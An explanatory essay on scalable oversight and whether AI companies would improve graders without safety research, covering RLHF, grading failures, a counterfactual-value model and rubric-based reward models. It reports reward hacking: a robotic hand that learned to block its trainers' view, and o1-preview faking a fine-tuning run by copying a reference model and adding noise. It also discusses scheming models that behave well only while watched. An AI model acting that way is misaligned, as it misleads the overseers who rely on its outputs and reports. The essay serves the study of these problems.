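# What scalable oversight research adds when AI companies already want better feedback

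## Scalable oversight and the claim that companies will do it anyway

Scalable oversight is AI safety research into ways to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot reliably judge by themselves, such as a very large piece of software or a research plan in a field with few experts. This matters for safety because developers shape an AI system's behaviour largely by scoring what it produces, so bad scoring leads to bad behaviour. Companies also have a commercial reason to score difficult work well, since it lets them sell systems that are good at it. Anyone who funds or does this research for the sake of safety therefore has to ask how much of it AI companies would do anyway.

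### How a model learns from a grader

Suppose a company wants a language model to summarize news. It gives the model an article about a town council meeting and has it write two summaries. Summary A says the council approved repairs to an old bridge and postponed a decision on a new one. Summary B reads more smoothly but says the council approved the new bridge. A paid rater reads the article, compares the two summaries and picks A.

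One choice teaches very little, so the company collects many thousands of them and uses them to train a second model, the reward model, which learns to predict which output a rater would prefer. The reward model gives every summary a number. In the usual set-up the gap between two numbers fixes the predicted chance that a rater prefers one summary to the other:

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

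Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. Equal scores mean even odds that the rater picks A, and a one-point lead for A means about a 73% chance. If the reward model gave even odds and the rater picked A, training nudges r(A) up and r(B) down. The company then has the summarizing model write many new summaries. The reward model scores them, so no person needs to read most of them, and training makes the summarizing model more likely to produce high-scoring summaries.

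This procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide it into the same three steps of collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimizing against it. The scores or corrections a model learns from are its training signal, and whatever produces them is the grader. A grader can be a person, a program that runs tests, a reward model or another AI. Scores or critiques written by an AI are called AI feedback. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes Constitutional AI, a well-known version, as partly replacing continuous human judgment with written principles.

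The example assumes that the rater noticed B was wrong. Suppose instead that the rater has fifteen minutes to compare summaries of a two-hundred-page report on a drug trial. Summary B leaves out a side effect that appears only in an appendix, but it still reads more smoothly than A, so the rater picks it. Training treats that choice as correct, so the reward model learns that summaries like B are good, and the summarizing model learns to write more of them.

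Casper and colleagues describe this as a difference between what is good and what people evaluate positively, which a model can exploit. They cite an experiment in which people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. They also describe a robotic hand that was supposed to learn to grasp an object. Its human trainers saw only a flat image of the scene, so they could not tell whether the hand was moving towards the object or just into their line of sight to it. They rewarded the hand for blocking their view, and it learned to do that instead.

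A reward model also adds its own errors, because it only imitates the raters. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, discusses an early summarization project in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). When the researchers optimized too hard against their reward model, the summaries became repetitive and sometimes offensive. They had to add a penalty for straying too far from the way people write summaries.

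More raters, or better-paid ones, would help with some of this. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, explains why he expected them to stop helping eventually. As AI improves, it takes on harder tasks, but people's ability to evaluate them does not improve with it. He thought RLHF would start to fail around the point where the tasks become too hard for people to evaluate reliably.

### What researchers mean by scalable oversight

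"Scalable oversight" has several meanings, and whether companies will do it anyway depends on which one is meant. Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016 as the effective use of limited human oversight to train AI, a definition that *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) restates. By that definition, a company that gets the same results from half as many raters has made progress, and hardly anyone doubts that companies want to do so. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) uses the term for supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Using fewer raters doesn't help with that problem, and neither does hiring ten times as many if they all miss the same errors.

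Other uses of the term differ more. The LessWrong page *Scalable Oversight*, as of December 2025, defines it as an approach in which AIs supervise each other. The page places this approach under AI control, the study of how to stay safe even with untrustworthy models, and notes in a footnote that people used to class it differently. Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, uses the term for something closer to inspection, in which AI agents search for situations where a deployed system fails. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) lists scalable oversight and the detection of scheming models as separate items, though other writers would expect one to include the other.

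Here, scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI on work that unaided people cannot judge reliably. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) has the closest published definition, which describes the problem as giving accurate training supervision when a task is too complex for people to understand and verify directly. This leaves open whether a method still works when the model is trying to defeat it.

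Three ideas come up repeatedly in scalable oversight research. In AI critique, a second model points out possible flaws in an output and a person checks whether they are real, which should be much easier than finding them. In debate, AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge, and training rewards the winner. In sandwiching, which Cotra proposed, researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than a group of experts. They then test whether the less capable group can, with help, reproduce the experts' judgments.

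Sandwiching is a way to test the other methods. In one of Cotra's examples, people fluent in both English and French train a model to translate. Then people who know only one of the languages try to train one equally well, perhaps with AI systems that explain terms or break the problem into parts. Researchers can compare the results with the bilingual group's to see how close the second group came.

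The obvious limit is that an expert has to supply the correct answers. Leike preferred a test that needs no expert answer key. Researchers plant a flaw in a real answer, show evaluators either the original or the damaged version, and check whether they find the flaw more often with AI help. In a summarization experiment, people given AI critiques found more flaws. A listener at his talk objected that evaluators might be detecting traces of the tampering instead of the flaw itself, and Leike agreed that this was an open question.

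Most scalable oversight work is still at the research stage. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls the evidence for debate mainly theoretical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reported in October 2026 that there was no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### Three kinds of grading failure

Grading errors differ in whether anybody finds out about them, and in whether the model was aiming for them.

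Errors on checkable work are ordinary mistakes that users can notice. For example, a tired rater might choose an article summary that names the wrong bridge, and a resident of the town might then check the article and complain. Many such errors occur in software, where users see a program crash. Casper and colleagues attribute these mistakes to inattention, time pressure and payment per item, which tempts raters to hurry. They classify them as tractable, meaning that a company can reduce them without giving up RLHF.

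Errors on hard-to-check work last longer because no quick test exists. If a model makes a poor recommendation about which research programme to pursue, the results will take years, and experts may still disagree about them afterwards. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes the hardest tasks to check as those on which experts often disagree, no program can settle the matter, and verifying an answer may not be much easier than producing one. After heavy use of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, his impression was that AI systems were improving faster at making their work look good than at the work itself, especially where checking is hard. This is one person's experience, and he warns that he gives the models unusually long and difficult jobs. But he suspects the same mechanism as in the drug-trial example. If graders reward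 the plan that convinces them, training produces convincing plans without anyone having to intend deception.

Models can also exploit errors on purpose. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score by a route the developer did not intend. Reward hacking is possible because scores only stand in for what developers want. For example, user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and unit tests (small automatic checks on code) stand in for working software (Rogero, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, 2026). A model can find a gap between the score and the goal by accident, as the robotic hand did. But the 2025 essay *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that newer models often reason about how someone will evaluate them and then act on that reasoning. In one of its cases, the evaluation group METR asked OpenAI's o1-preview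 to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model (gives an existing model further training). After several failed attempts, o1-preview rewrote the script to copy a reference model and add random noise to it, so that the result would look as if the training had taken place.

A reward-seeking model consistently aims at whatever the grader rewards, even against the wishes of its users or developers. A scheming model behaves well while watched so that it can pursue other goals later. A grader may score every one of a schemer's outputs correctly, but developers can still draw the wrong conclusion from those scores about how the model will behave when nobody is grading. Greenblatt attributes the behaviour he saw to a jumble of habits that flawed grading had reinforced, rather than to sabotage by a scheming model.

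Deliberate exploitation can also happen on checkable work, as the fake fine-tuning shows, so the categories overlap. It still needs separate treatment because average-case feedback quality, meaning how often the grader is right on ordinary outputs, doesn't reveal it. Suppose a grader judges 99% of ordinary outputs correctly and errs only on claims in appendices. A model unaware of this flaw will occasionally benefit from it, while a model that has discovered it can put every false claim in an appendix. The grader's average-case feedback quality is 99% in both cases, so the developer can't use it to tell which model is in training.

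### Two views of what companies will do

One view is that companies will build better graders because customers pay for what better graders produce. An assistant that invents facts or fakes its test results is a worse product. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* urges safety researchers to work on reward hacking, but acknowledges that it also holds back the companies' own training. The argument also covers difficult work, since a company that hopes to sell superhuman research or engineering will need some way to train for it. A commenter under the forum post *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* argues that once superhuman supervision becomes tractable, it would be unreasonable for a profit-maximizing company not to make it a top priority, so alignment researchers should spend their time elsewhere. Andrew Critch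 made a similar judgment in 2020 about preference learning, the study of how AI systems can learn what people want. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, he gave it 1 out of 10 for helpfulness against existential risk. For neglect, he gave it 5 out of 10 for 2015 and 1 for 2020, and forecast 0 for 2030. He called the scores entirely subjective. If this view is right, a safety researcher who improves graders mostly speeds up work that companies would have done anyway, and helps them sell their products.

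The opposing view is that companies will fix the failures that lose them customers and neglect those that are invisible or deliberate on the model's part. A client persuaded by a mistaken strategy report does not ask for a refund, and a scheming model causes no complaints while it behaves well. Cotra, answering the objection that her proposal was too close to profit-seeking, argued that a business will choose the easiest tasks it can sell, hire the best available overseers and rely on tricks specific to one product. A safety researcher would choose a hard task on purpose and withhold the experts, to learn what happens when none are available. A similar worry about reward hacking is that a company in a hurry may train away the cheating it can see without checking whether any remains. People who hold this view accept that companies want good feedback, but they think the commercial incentive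 to improve it will run out while the danger remains.

Much of the disagreement is about how far improvements on checkable work carry over to other work. In one possibility from Redwood Research's essay, a company gathers good data only on tasks that are fairly easy to verify and matter most for building its next model, in which case hard-to-check safety research may gain very little. Or the company might find general methods that make a model's good conduct on graded tasks carry over to ungraded ones. Greenblatt thinks this would probably solve most or all of the problem if the models were not scheming, but would by default do very little if they were.

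## How to estimate what a research project changes

A project's counterfactual value is the difference between what happens with the work and what would have happened without it. Funders have to guess this value because nobody can observe what AI companies would have done without safety researchers. A simple model splits the guess into parts that people can debate separately.

### A simple model

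Suppose a research group proposes a new way to build graders. The work makes the world safer only if the method works and companies then use it. Timing matters too. The group has to deliver the method before people need it, and companies left to themselves would have to be too late. The project may also do harm, because better graders can make AI systems more capable sooner. Putting this together:

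value = q × a × p × r − c

Here q is the chance that the method works, and a is the chance that companies use it if it does. For a method that works and that companies are willing to use, p is the chance that the research delivers it in time when companies alone would be too late. Finally, r is the risk that the method removes when companies use it, and c is the harm from speeding up AI.

The numbers in this example are invented. Project A improves graders in general, and Project B builds graders that still work when a model is trying to deceive them. If everything goes right, either project lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point, say from 10% to 9%. For now, we assume c is zero.

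| Project | q | a | p | r | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: better graders in general | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 1% | 0.0225% |
| B: graders for deceptive models | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1% | 0.035% |

Companies want better graders for their own reasons, so in 95% of cases Project A's success doesn't change whether the method arrives in time. Project B will probably fail, but if it succeeds, it probably supplies something that companies would not have had. An estimate that left out p would rate A nine times as valuable as B, because A is five times as likely to work and companies are nearly twice as likely to use it.

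A becomes worth more than B once A's p exceeds about 7.8%, since 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.078 × 1% is roughly 0.035%. A would also be worth more if B's chance of working were 5% instead of 10%, which would lower B's value to 0.0175%. Still, the two views of what companies will do differ mostly about p. Someone who thinks companies will handle general feedback might put A's p at 1%, and someone who doubts it might say 30%. Those guesses make A worth 0.0045% and 0.135%, a thirtyfold difference, whereas a higher estimate of A's chance of working could at most double its value.

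Giving both projects the same r is also a choice. A funder who thinks deceptive models account for most of the danger should give B a larger r. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra treats scheming models as the scariest single source of risk. But she thinks a significant share of the total risk comes from more mundane training failures and avoidable mistakes, and she expects work on feedback to help more with those than with scheming.

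### Turning a delay into a probability

It's hard to intuit whether p is 5% or 8%, but easier to estimate how many months behind the companies would have been without the project.

Suppose the moment when people need the method is equally likely to fall at any point in the next ten years. Researchers would finish Project A in two years, and companies would finish it on their own in two and a half. Project A then matters only if the moment falls in that half-year gap, a chance of 0.5 / 10, or 5%. Researchers would finish Project B in three years, but companies wouldn't finish it within the decade. Project B matters if the moment falls in the last seven years, a chance of 7 / 10, or 70%. These are the values of p in the table.

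The break-even point of 7.8% corresponds to a lead of just over nine months. So the funder's choice in this example depends on whether companies would be six months behind the researchers or ten, which is an uncomfortably small difference. For comparison, Cotra guessed that the 2020 summarization project, which Paul Christiano led out of concern about long-term risk, came about a year before anyone else would have published something of similar scale and quality. A one-year lead would make p 10% and put A ahead. But her guess was about when a similar paper would be published, and a company could adopt the method before or after that.

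The length of the window matters as much as the lead. If the critical moment will come within three years, A's half-year lead gives a p of about 17%, and A's value rises to 0.075%. B's researchers finish just as the window closes, so B is worth nothing. Cotra expected that most practical know-how, such as how to choose and train raters, what to ask them and how to combine their answers, would "eventually be developed anyway". She still thought that speeding it up could be quite valuable, especially if powerful AI came soon.

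Short timelines make each month of lead more valuable, but they also rule out projects that take too long, so they don't automatically favour the more ambitious project.

### Counting the people already at work

Funders often use neglectedness, meaning how little effort a problem receives or will receive from others, as a shortcut. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, includes it as one of four factors in its guide *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, along with the scale of the problem, how solvable it is, and personal fit. 80,000 Hours explains neglectedness through diminishing returns, as when the first people to pick fruit from a tree take what hangs lowest and later pickers have to work harder for each piece.

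One simple version of this assumes that every doubling of effort brings the same amount of progress. The gain from adding one more researcher then roughly halves each time the number of researchers doubles, so the 11th researcher adds almost ten times as much as the 101st.

AI safety looks neglected if you count the people working on it. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) lists 68 active organisations doing technical safety work and estimates that they employ the equivalent of 620 full-time staff, about twice the author's estimate for 2022. Individual lines of oversight research are far smaller. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that between 2 and 20 full-time researchers work on weak-to-strong generalization, which uses weaker models to supervise stronger ones.

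These counts are poor evidence about p because they miss many people who do safety work without using the label. A university researcher in technical safety raised this objection in the comments on the growth analysis, saying that it counts people at AI safety organisations. The author agreed that the total would miss, for example, a language-model researcher who splits their time between running benchmarks and developing new alignment methods. This would be a modest undercount for most causes, but it is a serious problem for scalable oversight because the missing people include company staff who improve graders to sell a better product, and they are the ones who might make Project A redundant.

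The answer also depends on which projects one counts. In 2021 Cotra guessed that up to hundreds of millions of dollars a year might be spent on all projects using human demonstrations and feedback, compared with tens of millions on other alignment research. By that measure, feedback wasn't especially neglected. But she strongly suspected that few if any commercial projects resembled the sandwiching projects she proposed. Both judgments can be right, and a funder can make the same grant look redundant or essential by citing only one of them.

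A headcount also covers only one point in time, while p depends on what others will do before the method is needed. In the growth analysis, the number of technical staff grows by a fitted 21% a year, which would double the field in less than four years. Such forecasts can be wrong. The author's earlier model predicted 484 people for 2025, but the new count is 620. Companies can increase their effort even faster once a problem starts to cost them money, because they can reassign engineers they already employ.

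Finally, few people may work on a problem because it is nearly hopeless. In the formula, neglect can raise p, but it doesn't raise q. If Project B had a p of 0.7 but no chance of working, it would be worth nothing despite being extremely neglected.

### Why the speed of AI progress matters

Which problems companies will get to in time depends partly on how gradually AI becomes powerful. Buck Shlegeris (2022) compares two possibilities in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*. "Takeoff" is the transition from AI that is merely useful to AI that could transform or endanger the world.

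If takeoff is fast, the systems that exist beforehand are too weak to show the important problems, so industry has little reason to work on those problems. People who worry about catastrophe should then assume that they will do most of the relevant research themselves. They can pick a technical problem and try to solve it, as in any other field.

If takeoff is slow, powerful AI is already a very large business before anyone builds a system that could take over. Many alignment problems then show up in products, where they are annoying or harmful but not catastrophic, and companies put many people to work on them. Shlegeris describes today's safety researchers as collaborating across time with a larger group of later researchers, who may not be cautious enough or plan far enough ahead. The useful work now is to predict which parts of the problem the later researchers will neglect or notice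 too late, and to start on those.

Slow takeoff lowers p for any problem that shows up early. Reward hacking, for example, is already visible in commercial models, which is a reason to give general grader improvements a low p. Slow takeoff lowers p much less for a problem that stays hidden until models are very capable. Even for a problem that appears early, p could stay high if companies train away only the part that users can see.

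Industrial fixes may also fail to carry over to other kinds of AI. Cotra gives self-driving cars as an example of commercial AI that relies on hard-coded behaviour and knowledge of one domain. Such fixes can make a car drive well without helping anyone supervise an AI scientist. So a company may spend ten years on work called alignment without producing the method that Project A or Project B would have produced.

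A large late effort also can't always replace a small early one. Some steps, such as running a long experiment, finding out that a popular idea is wrong, or persuading every major developer to accept an unwelcome result, take calendar time no matter how many people work on them. If a method needs six years of such work and takeoff lasts five, waiting for industry to notice the problem will be too late, even though takeoff is slow. Shlegeris's argument is a good reason to lower p for visible problems with quick fixes, but a much weaker reason to neglect slow research on problems that only look easy to postpone.

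### Better methods and new researchers

The formula treats a method as either arriving in time or not. In practice, companies may build a version of it without the research, and the research may lead them to a better one.

The model can handle this with one more term. Let s be the chance that both the researchers and the companies would be in time, and let d be the extra risk that the researchers' version removes compared with the companies' own. Then:

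value = q × a × (p × r + s × d) − c

In the ten-year example, companies would have their own version of Project A after two and a half years, so s is 0.75. If their version removes 0.9 percentage points of risk and the researchers' version removes the full 1, d is 0.1 and Project A's value rises from 0.0225% to about 0.056%, well above B's. About 60% of that value comes from the higher quality of the researchers' version and 40% from its earlier arrival. A is worth more than B once the researchers' version removes about 0.04 percentage points more risk than the companies' version.

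This is probably the best reply to the claim that general work on graders is redundant, but it needs evidence that companies would settle for something worse and would adopt the better version if they had it. One reason to expect them to settle is that, as Cotra notes, commercial projects often have a right size of model for the job, so they gain little from a technique that would also work on a model a hundred times bigger. Adoption is less certain. One safeguard in *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* is to deploy a system only if unaided people and people with AI help both conclude that it is safe. That should catch more failures than either check alone, but it would also block more products, so *a* might be low even if *d* is large, as can easily happen when a safer version costs more.

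Early projects also produce researchers. Cotra suggests that, for most people, the value of joining a field rises at first and then falls as the field grows. When almost nobody works on a problem, a newcomer has no one to learn from, an experienced researcher has no one to hire, and nobody else would understand a result and act on it. Each new arrival makes the next one more useful, so the value of joining rises. Later, mentors and colleagues are plentiful but the easiest projects have been done, and the value of joining falls in the way 80,000 Hours describes.

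A low headcount can therefore mean either that the best opportunities are still open or that the field is too small for a newcomer to get much done. Cotra's intuition in 2021 was that empirical alignment work was near the part of the curve where returns increase, though she added that this could change quickly. The number of technical safety staff has roughly doubled since 2022, so her judgment may no longer hold. The turning point may also differ between topics. A line of research with a dozen people can be short of mentors even when the wider field is crowded.

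The paper may be a small part of the value of a project early in the curve. Cotra thought that an engineer with a strong general background could retrain in machine learning in 6 to 12 months and start contributing under a lead researcher. If Project A trains five engineers this way and they later move to Project B, some of B's eventual success is due to A. Cotra also hoped that early researchers could set the agenda and standards for later engineers. She thought those engineers might care anywhere from a little to a lot about whether a technique was general and would work on stronger models.

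She also claims that it matters who does the work, even when the work looks the same. In her example, an engineer who uses human feedback to improve Facebook's news feed might develop a relevant technique, but would be much less likely to spend a whole career on questions about more powerful AI. Someone concerned about long-term risk would look for ways to make each experiment resemble the future problem, and would share the experience with other safety researchers.

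This seems right about the choice of the next project, where motives can matter most. It is less convincing for a narrow task that a manager has already specified. If a safety-minded researcher fills a post that the company would have filled anyway, the gain is only the difference between that researcher and the person the company would have hired instead. Some of those five trainees may also go on to make AI more capable instead of joining Project B, which is a downside of the same training.

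### Harm from speeding up AI

So far c has been zero, but even a small c would matter because the benefits in the example are so small. If Project A raised the risk of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, it would lose almost half its value, and an increase of 0.0225 points would cancel all of it. The formula subtracts c without multiplying it by q or a because a grader that fails at its safety purpose can still make a product more capable, and a promising demonstration can attract investors even if no company uses the method.

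Cotra gives a rough argument that c is small for this kind of work. In 2021, spending on AI as a whole was about a hundred times the spending on the empirical alignment work she had in mind. An extra dollar of alignment work would therefore have to attract about $100 of investment in faster AI to boost both by the same proportion. She thought that unlikely, because investors were already excited and the researchers would partly displace people who would have done similar work for profit. She also wasn't convinced that faster AI would be harmful on balance. However, she conceded that impressive demonstrations are more likely than written arguments to attract money.

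The argument is incomplete because it compares spending, and a good idea can speed up AI far more than the cost of finding it would suggest. RLHF is the obvious case to examine, though people still disagree about how much it sped up AI.

Estimates of c and p should also rest on the same assumption about what companies would have done without the project, which its advocates can easily miss. If companies would have built the same grader six months later, the project brings forward its commercial benefits by only six months, and that is a fair reason to make c small. But p is then limited to the benefit of having the method six months earlier, and the researcher can't take credit for the whole method.

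### When "someone else will do it" stops being true

All of this assumes that one project leaves everybody else's behaviour more or less unchanged. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, warns in *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* that this assumption can fail abruptly. He would rather see developers train AI systems on simpler tasks that people feel competent to judge, and build broad agreement against more ambitious goals such as an AI chief executive. From that point of view, much of scalable oversight looks like research into making AI more capable. (He also worries that the argument for it is circular, since the AI assistant that helps with the checking has to be safe already.)

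Krueger accepts that "if we don't, someone else will" can sometimes justify the work, but says people should treat such arguments with "extreme caution". There are tipping points at which the argument stops applying and one person's choice has a large effect on norms. These tipping points differ between kinds of research, so a researcher can't learn from one field where the tipping point is in another.

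Suppose a hundred people know how to build a certain risky system, and a company needs five of them. As long as more than five are willing, a refusal makes no difference, because the company hires someone else. But once only five are willing, one more refusal stops the project. Someone who estimated their own influence from the first fifty refusals would get it badly wrong. Each refusal may also make others more likely, since it is easier to turn down a job that respected colleagues have turned down.

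One commenter on Krueger's post accepts the concern about norms but argues that he chose the wrong one. The commenter thinks the danger comes mainly from training bigger and more capable models, and would rather discourage those directly. On this view, a norm against aligning models to complex tasks would leave developers with smart systems that they could train only on signals from the outside world, which would invite reward hacking or deception. Krueger answered that the two norms need not conflict, because both would depend on people being worried enough about AI and coordinated enough to accept limits.

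The commenter is probably right that discouraging oversight research alone would be a poor way to slow AI down, since companies can keep enlarging their models without it. But Krueger's point about replaceability doesn't depend on his choice of norm. The point matters most for large funders, whose decisions other people copy. The formula gives a reasonable estimate of what changes if one donor in fifty stops paying for Project A. But if a donor who pays for half the field stops, researchers move to other topics, students choose different supervisors, and companies may change their own plans. Such a donor has to estimate the effect of the whole policy rather than add up the values of individual grants.

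## Why companies pay for better feedback

The effect of a project like A depends mostly on what companies would have done to improve graders without it. They would probably have done a lot, because a grader's mistakes end up in the product.

### From a bad test to an unhappy customer

Suppose a company trains a model to write payroll software and grades each program with unit tests on twelve sample employees. None of the twelve is on unpaid leave, so a program that keeps paying people on leave still gets full marks, and training makes such programs more likely. A customer installs one, overpays forty people, and complains. An engineer traces the mistake back to the tests, and the company pays someone to write better ones. The next model trains against tests that include employees on unpaid leave, and it learns to stop their pay.

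Nobody involved has to care about AI safety. The company fixes the grader because correcting payroll programs one at a time would cost more and the customer might otherwise go to a rival. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) criticizes how AI companies study their own products, but acknowledges that they revise their models after feedback from users and after red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

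The loop can also start inside the company. If a model's scores keep rising while its programs get no better, the company is wasting money on computing power, and its engineers can discover this by reading a sample of the programs. In the summarization project that Cotra described, too much training against a flawed reward model even made the summaries worse. A poor grader therefore lowers the return on the company's other spending on training, even if no customer complains.

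Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, thought the largest benefit of methods such as RLHF was that they make AI systems much more helpful. They also considered reputation and regulation as motives for this kind of work.

### Reusing an expert's judgment

Automatic tests are attractive graders because they run in seconds, as often as needed. But they require a verifiable right answer, as *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes. People also have to build the tests and the training environments, such as a working copy of a payroll system, in which a model can act and a program can check what it did.

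Much of what companies would like to sell has no such answer. In his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike gave the examples of judging which of two replies is better and whether an AI agent harmed anyone over a long series of actions. He said that for now companies could simply pay people to make these judgments.

Human feedback is expensive. Cotra's 2021 guess about spending on it is too old to show what companies pay now, but a single experiment shows how large the cost can be. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model on about 20,000 medical questions and had it write 16 answers to each, or 320,000 answers in one pass through the questions. If a doctor spent five minutes grading each answer, the work would take almost 27,000 hours, or about thirteen doctors working full-time for a year. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour,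 one pass would cost about $2.7 million.

Gunjal and colleagues, who work at the data company Scale AI, instead used rubrics, which are checklists for marking an answer. For each question, an AI model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 items and labelled each item essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A second, cheaper model then acted as judge and checked the answers against the rubric. In one version of the method, the score is the total weight of the items an answer satisfies, divided by the total weight of all the items:

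score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here w is an item's weight, and c is 1 if the answer satisfies the item and 0 if it doesn't. An automatic test is the special case of a rubric with one item. An invented rubric for the two drug-trial summaries, using the weights from the paper, could look like this:

| Item | Weight | Summary A | Summary B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports the side effect in the appendix | 1.0 (essential) | yes | no |
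| States the main result | 1.0 (essential) | yes | yes |
| Gives the number of patients | 0.7 (important) | yes | yes |
| Reads smoothly | 0.3 (optional) | no | yes |
| Avoids overstating the benefit | 0.9 (pitfall) | yes | yes |
| Score | | 0.92 | 0.74 |

The hurried rater preferred B because it read better, but A scores higher on the rubric. It does so only because whoever wrote the rubric knew about the appendix. The model that wrote the rubrics therefore also had a reference answer to each question, which stood in for an expert's knowledge.

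In a second version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single mark from 1 to 10. This version did best overall, because fixed weights are hard to get right. Gunjal and colleagues tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with marking rubrics written by doctors. The trained model scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained with an AI judge that gave marks from 1 to 10 without a rubric. A generic rubric for all questions did worse than rubrics written for each question, because it missed what mattered in particular cases.

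A smaller experiment separates the contribution of the checklist from that of the reference answer. Here the model trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and took its test on another 1,000:

| Grader during training | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| AI judge, mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| AI judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| AI-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
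| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone adds about 8 points, and together they add 12. So a company that already has good reference answers gains less from rubrics, about 4 points, than the headline comparison suggests. The last two rows probably matter more commercially. AI-written rubrics did as well as human ones, so a company with reference answers may not need to pay experts to write rubrics. Rubrics also helped the smallest judge models most, so a company can grade with a cheaper model.

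GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was the judge both in training and in the main HealthBench evaluation, so some of the gain could come from learning what that judge scores highly. A multiple-choice science test offers a partial check, because persuasive writing can't earn credit for a wrong answer. The relative gain on that test was up to 7%, which suggests that the improvement is real but may be smaller than the medical scores imply.

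### Reward models that write before they score

An ordinary reward model reads an answer and gives it a score. Newer ones write out their reasoning first. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes these models as closely related to AI judges that can either grade a single answer or compare several.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, with Tsinghua University. The grader, DeepSeek-GRM, first writes principles for judging answers to the question it is given. It then critiques the answers and scores each from 1 to 10. For the drug-trial summaries, it might write that omitting a harm is worse than clumsy prose, note what B leaves out, and mark B down.

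Researchers train the model in two stages. In the first, the model writes several judgments about answers whose ranking the researchers already know. They throw out the judgments that get the ranking wrong, along with any question the model always gets right, and train the model to imitate the rest. For some questions, they also tell the model which answer is best before it writes. This produces more usable judgments, but the model sometimes takes shortcuts in its critiques because it can work backwards from what it was told.

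The second stage is reinforcement learning with a simple score. The grader earns +1 if it ranks the best of several answers highest and −1 if it doesn't. The critiques themselves aren't scored, so the grader learns to write whatever critiques lead it to the right ranking. This is one way to train a critic without hiring people to assess criticism, but the critic also learns any errors in the rankings. If a rater in the training data preferred the smooth summary that left out the side effect, the grader earns +1 for agreeing.

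Because the grader writes something different each time, a company can run it many times on the same answers and add up the scores. Liu and colleagues also trained a second reward model to predict which judgments were correct, and used it to discard the worse half. They report accuracy averaged over four sets of tests, in which the grader has to pick the best answer:

| Grader | Average accuracy |
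| --- | --- |
| AI judge without the special training | 67.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgment | 69.9% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgments added up | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgments with the worse half removed | 72.8% |

The first four rows and the last use the same underlying 27-billion-parameter model. The error rate falls from 32.2% in the top row to 27.2% in the bottom row, a drop of about a sixth. This is a useful gain, but the best version still picks the wrong answer more than a quarter of the time. On the tests with checkable answers, the ordinary reward model scored higher than the best version, 66.7% to 63.2%.

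This method lets a company make a grader more accurate by using more computing power. On one of the test sets, adding up 32 judgments from the 27-billion-parameter grader did about as well as a single judgment from a 671-billion-parameter grader. However, Liu and colleagues tested only the grader and left its use in reinforcement learning for future work. Unlike the rubric experiments, their results don't show that a model trained against the grader would be better.

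Companies can combine these graders with automatic tests. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a project that used tests for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones, which worked better than either alone. Another project used rubrics on mathematics problems to penalize faulty reasoning that happened to reach the right answer, which checking only the answer would have rewarded. In the payroll example, tests could check the amounts, and a rubric could check that the program hasn't just memorized the twelve employees.

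This is fairly good evidence that *p* is low for general work on graders. DeepSeek's paper appeared in April 2025 and Scale AI's in July, and Gunjal and colleagues cite other groups that were working on checklists at the same time. A safety researcher who had thought of rubrics early that year would probably have been a few months ahead of industry at best. In the ten-year example, a three-month lead gives a *p* of 2.5%, half the value assumed for Project A. The evidence also suggests that companies improve graders even where a program can't check the work, since medicine isn't an especially easy subject.

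However, the commercial work drew on earlier safety research. Liu and colleagues trace the use of written principles for language models to Constitutional AI, which Delaney and colleagues class as safety research. Without Constitutional AI, companies might have taken longer to develop the graders they had in 2025. This affects how much credit the earlier project deserves, but a funder choosing a new project needs to know how far ahead of industry that project would be.

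### What companies publish

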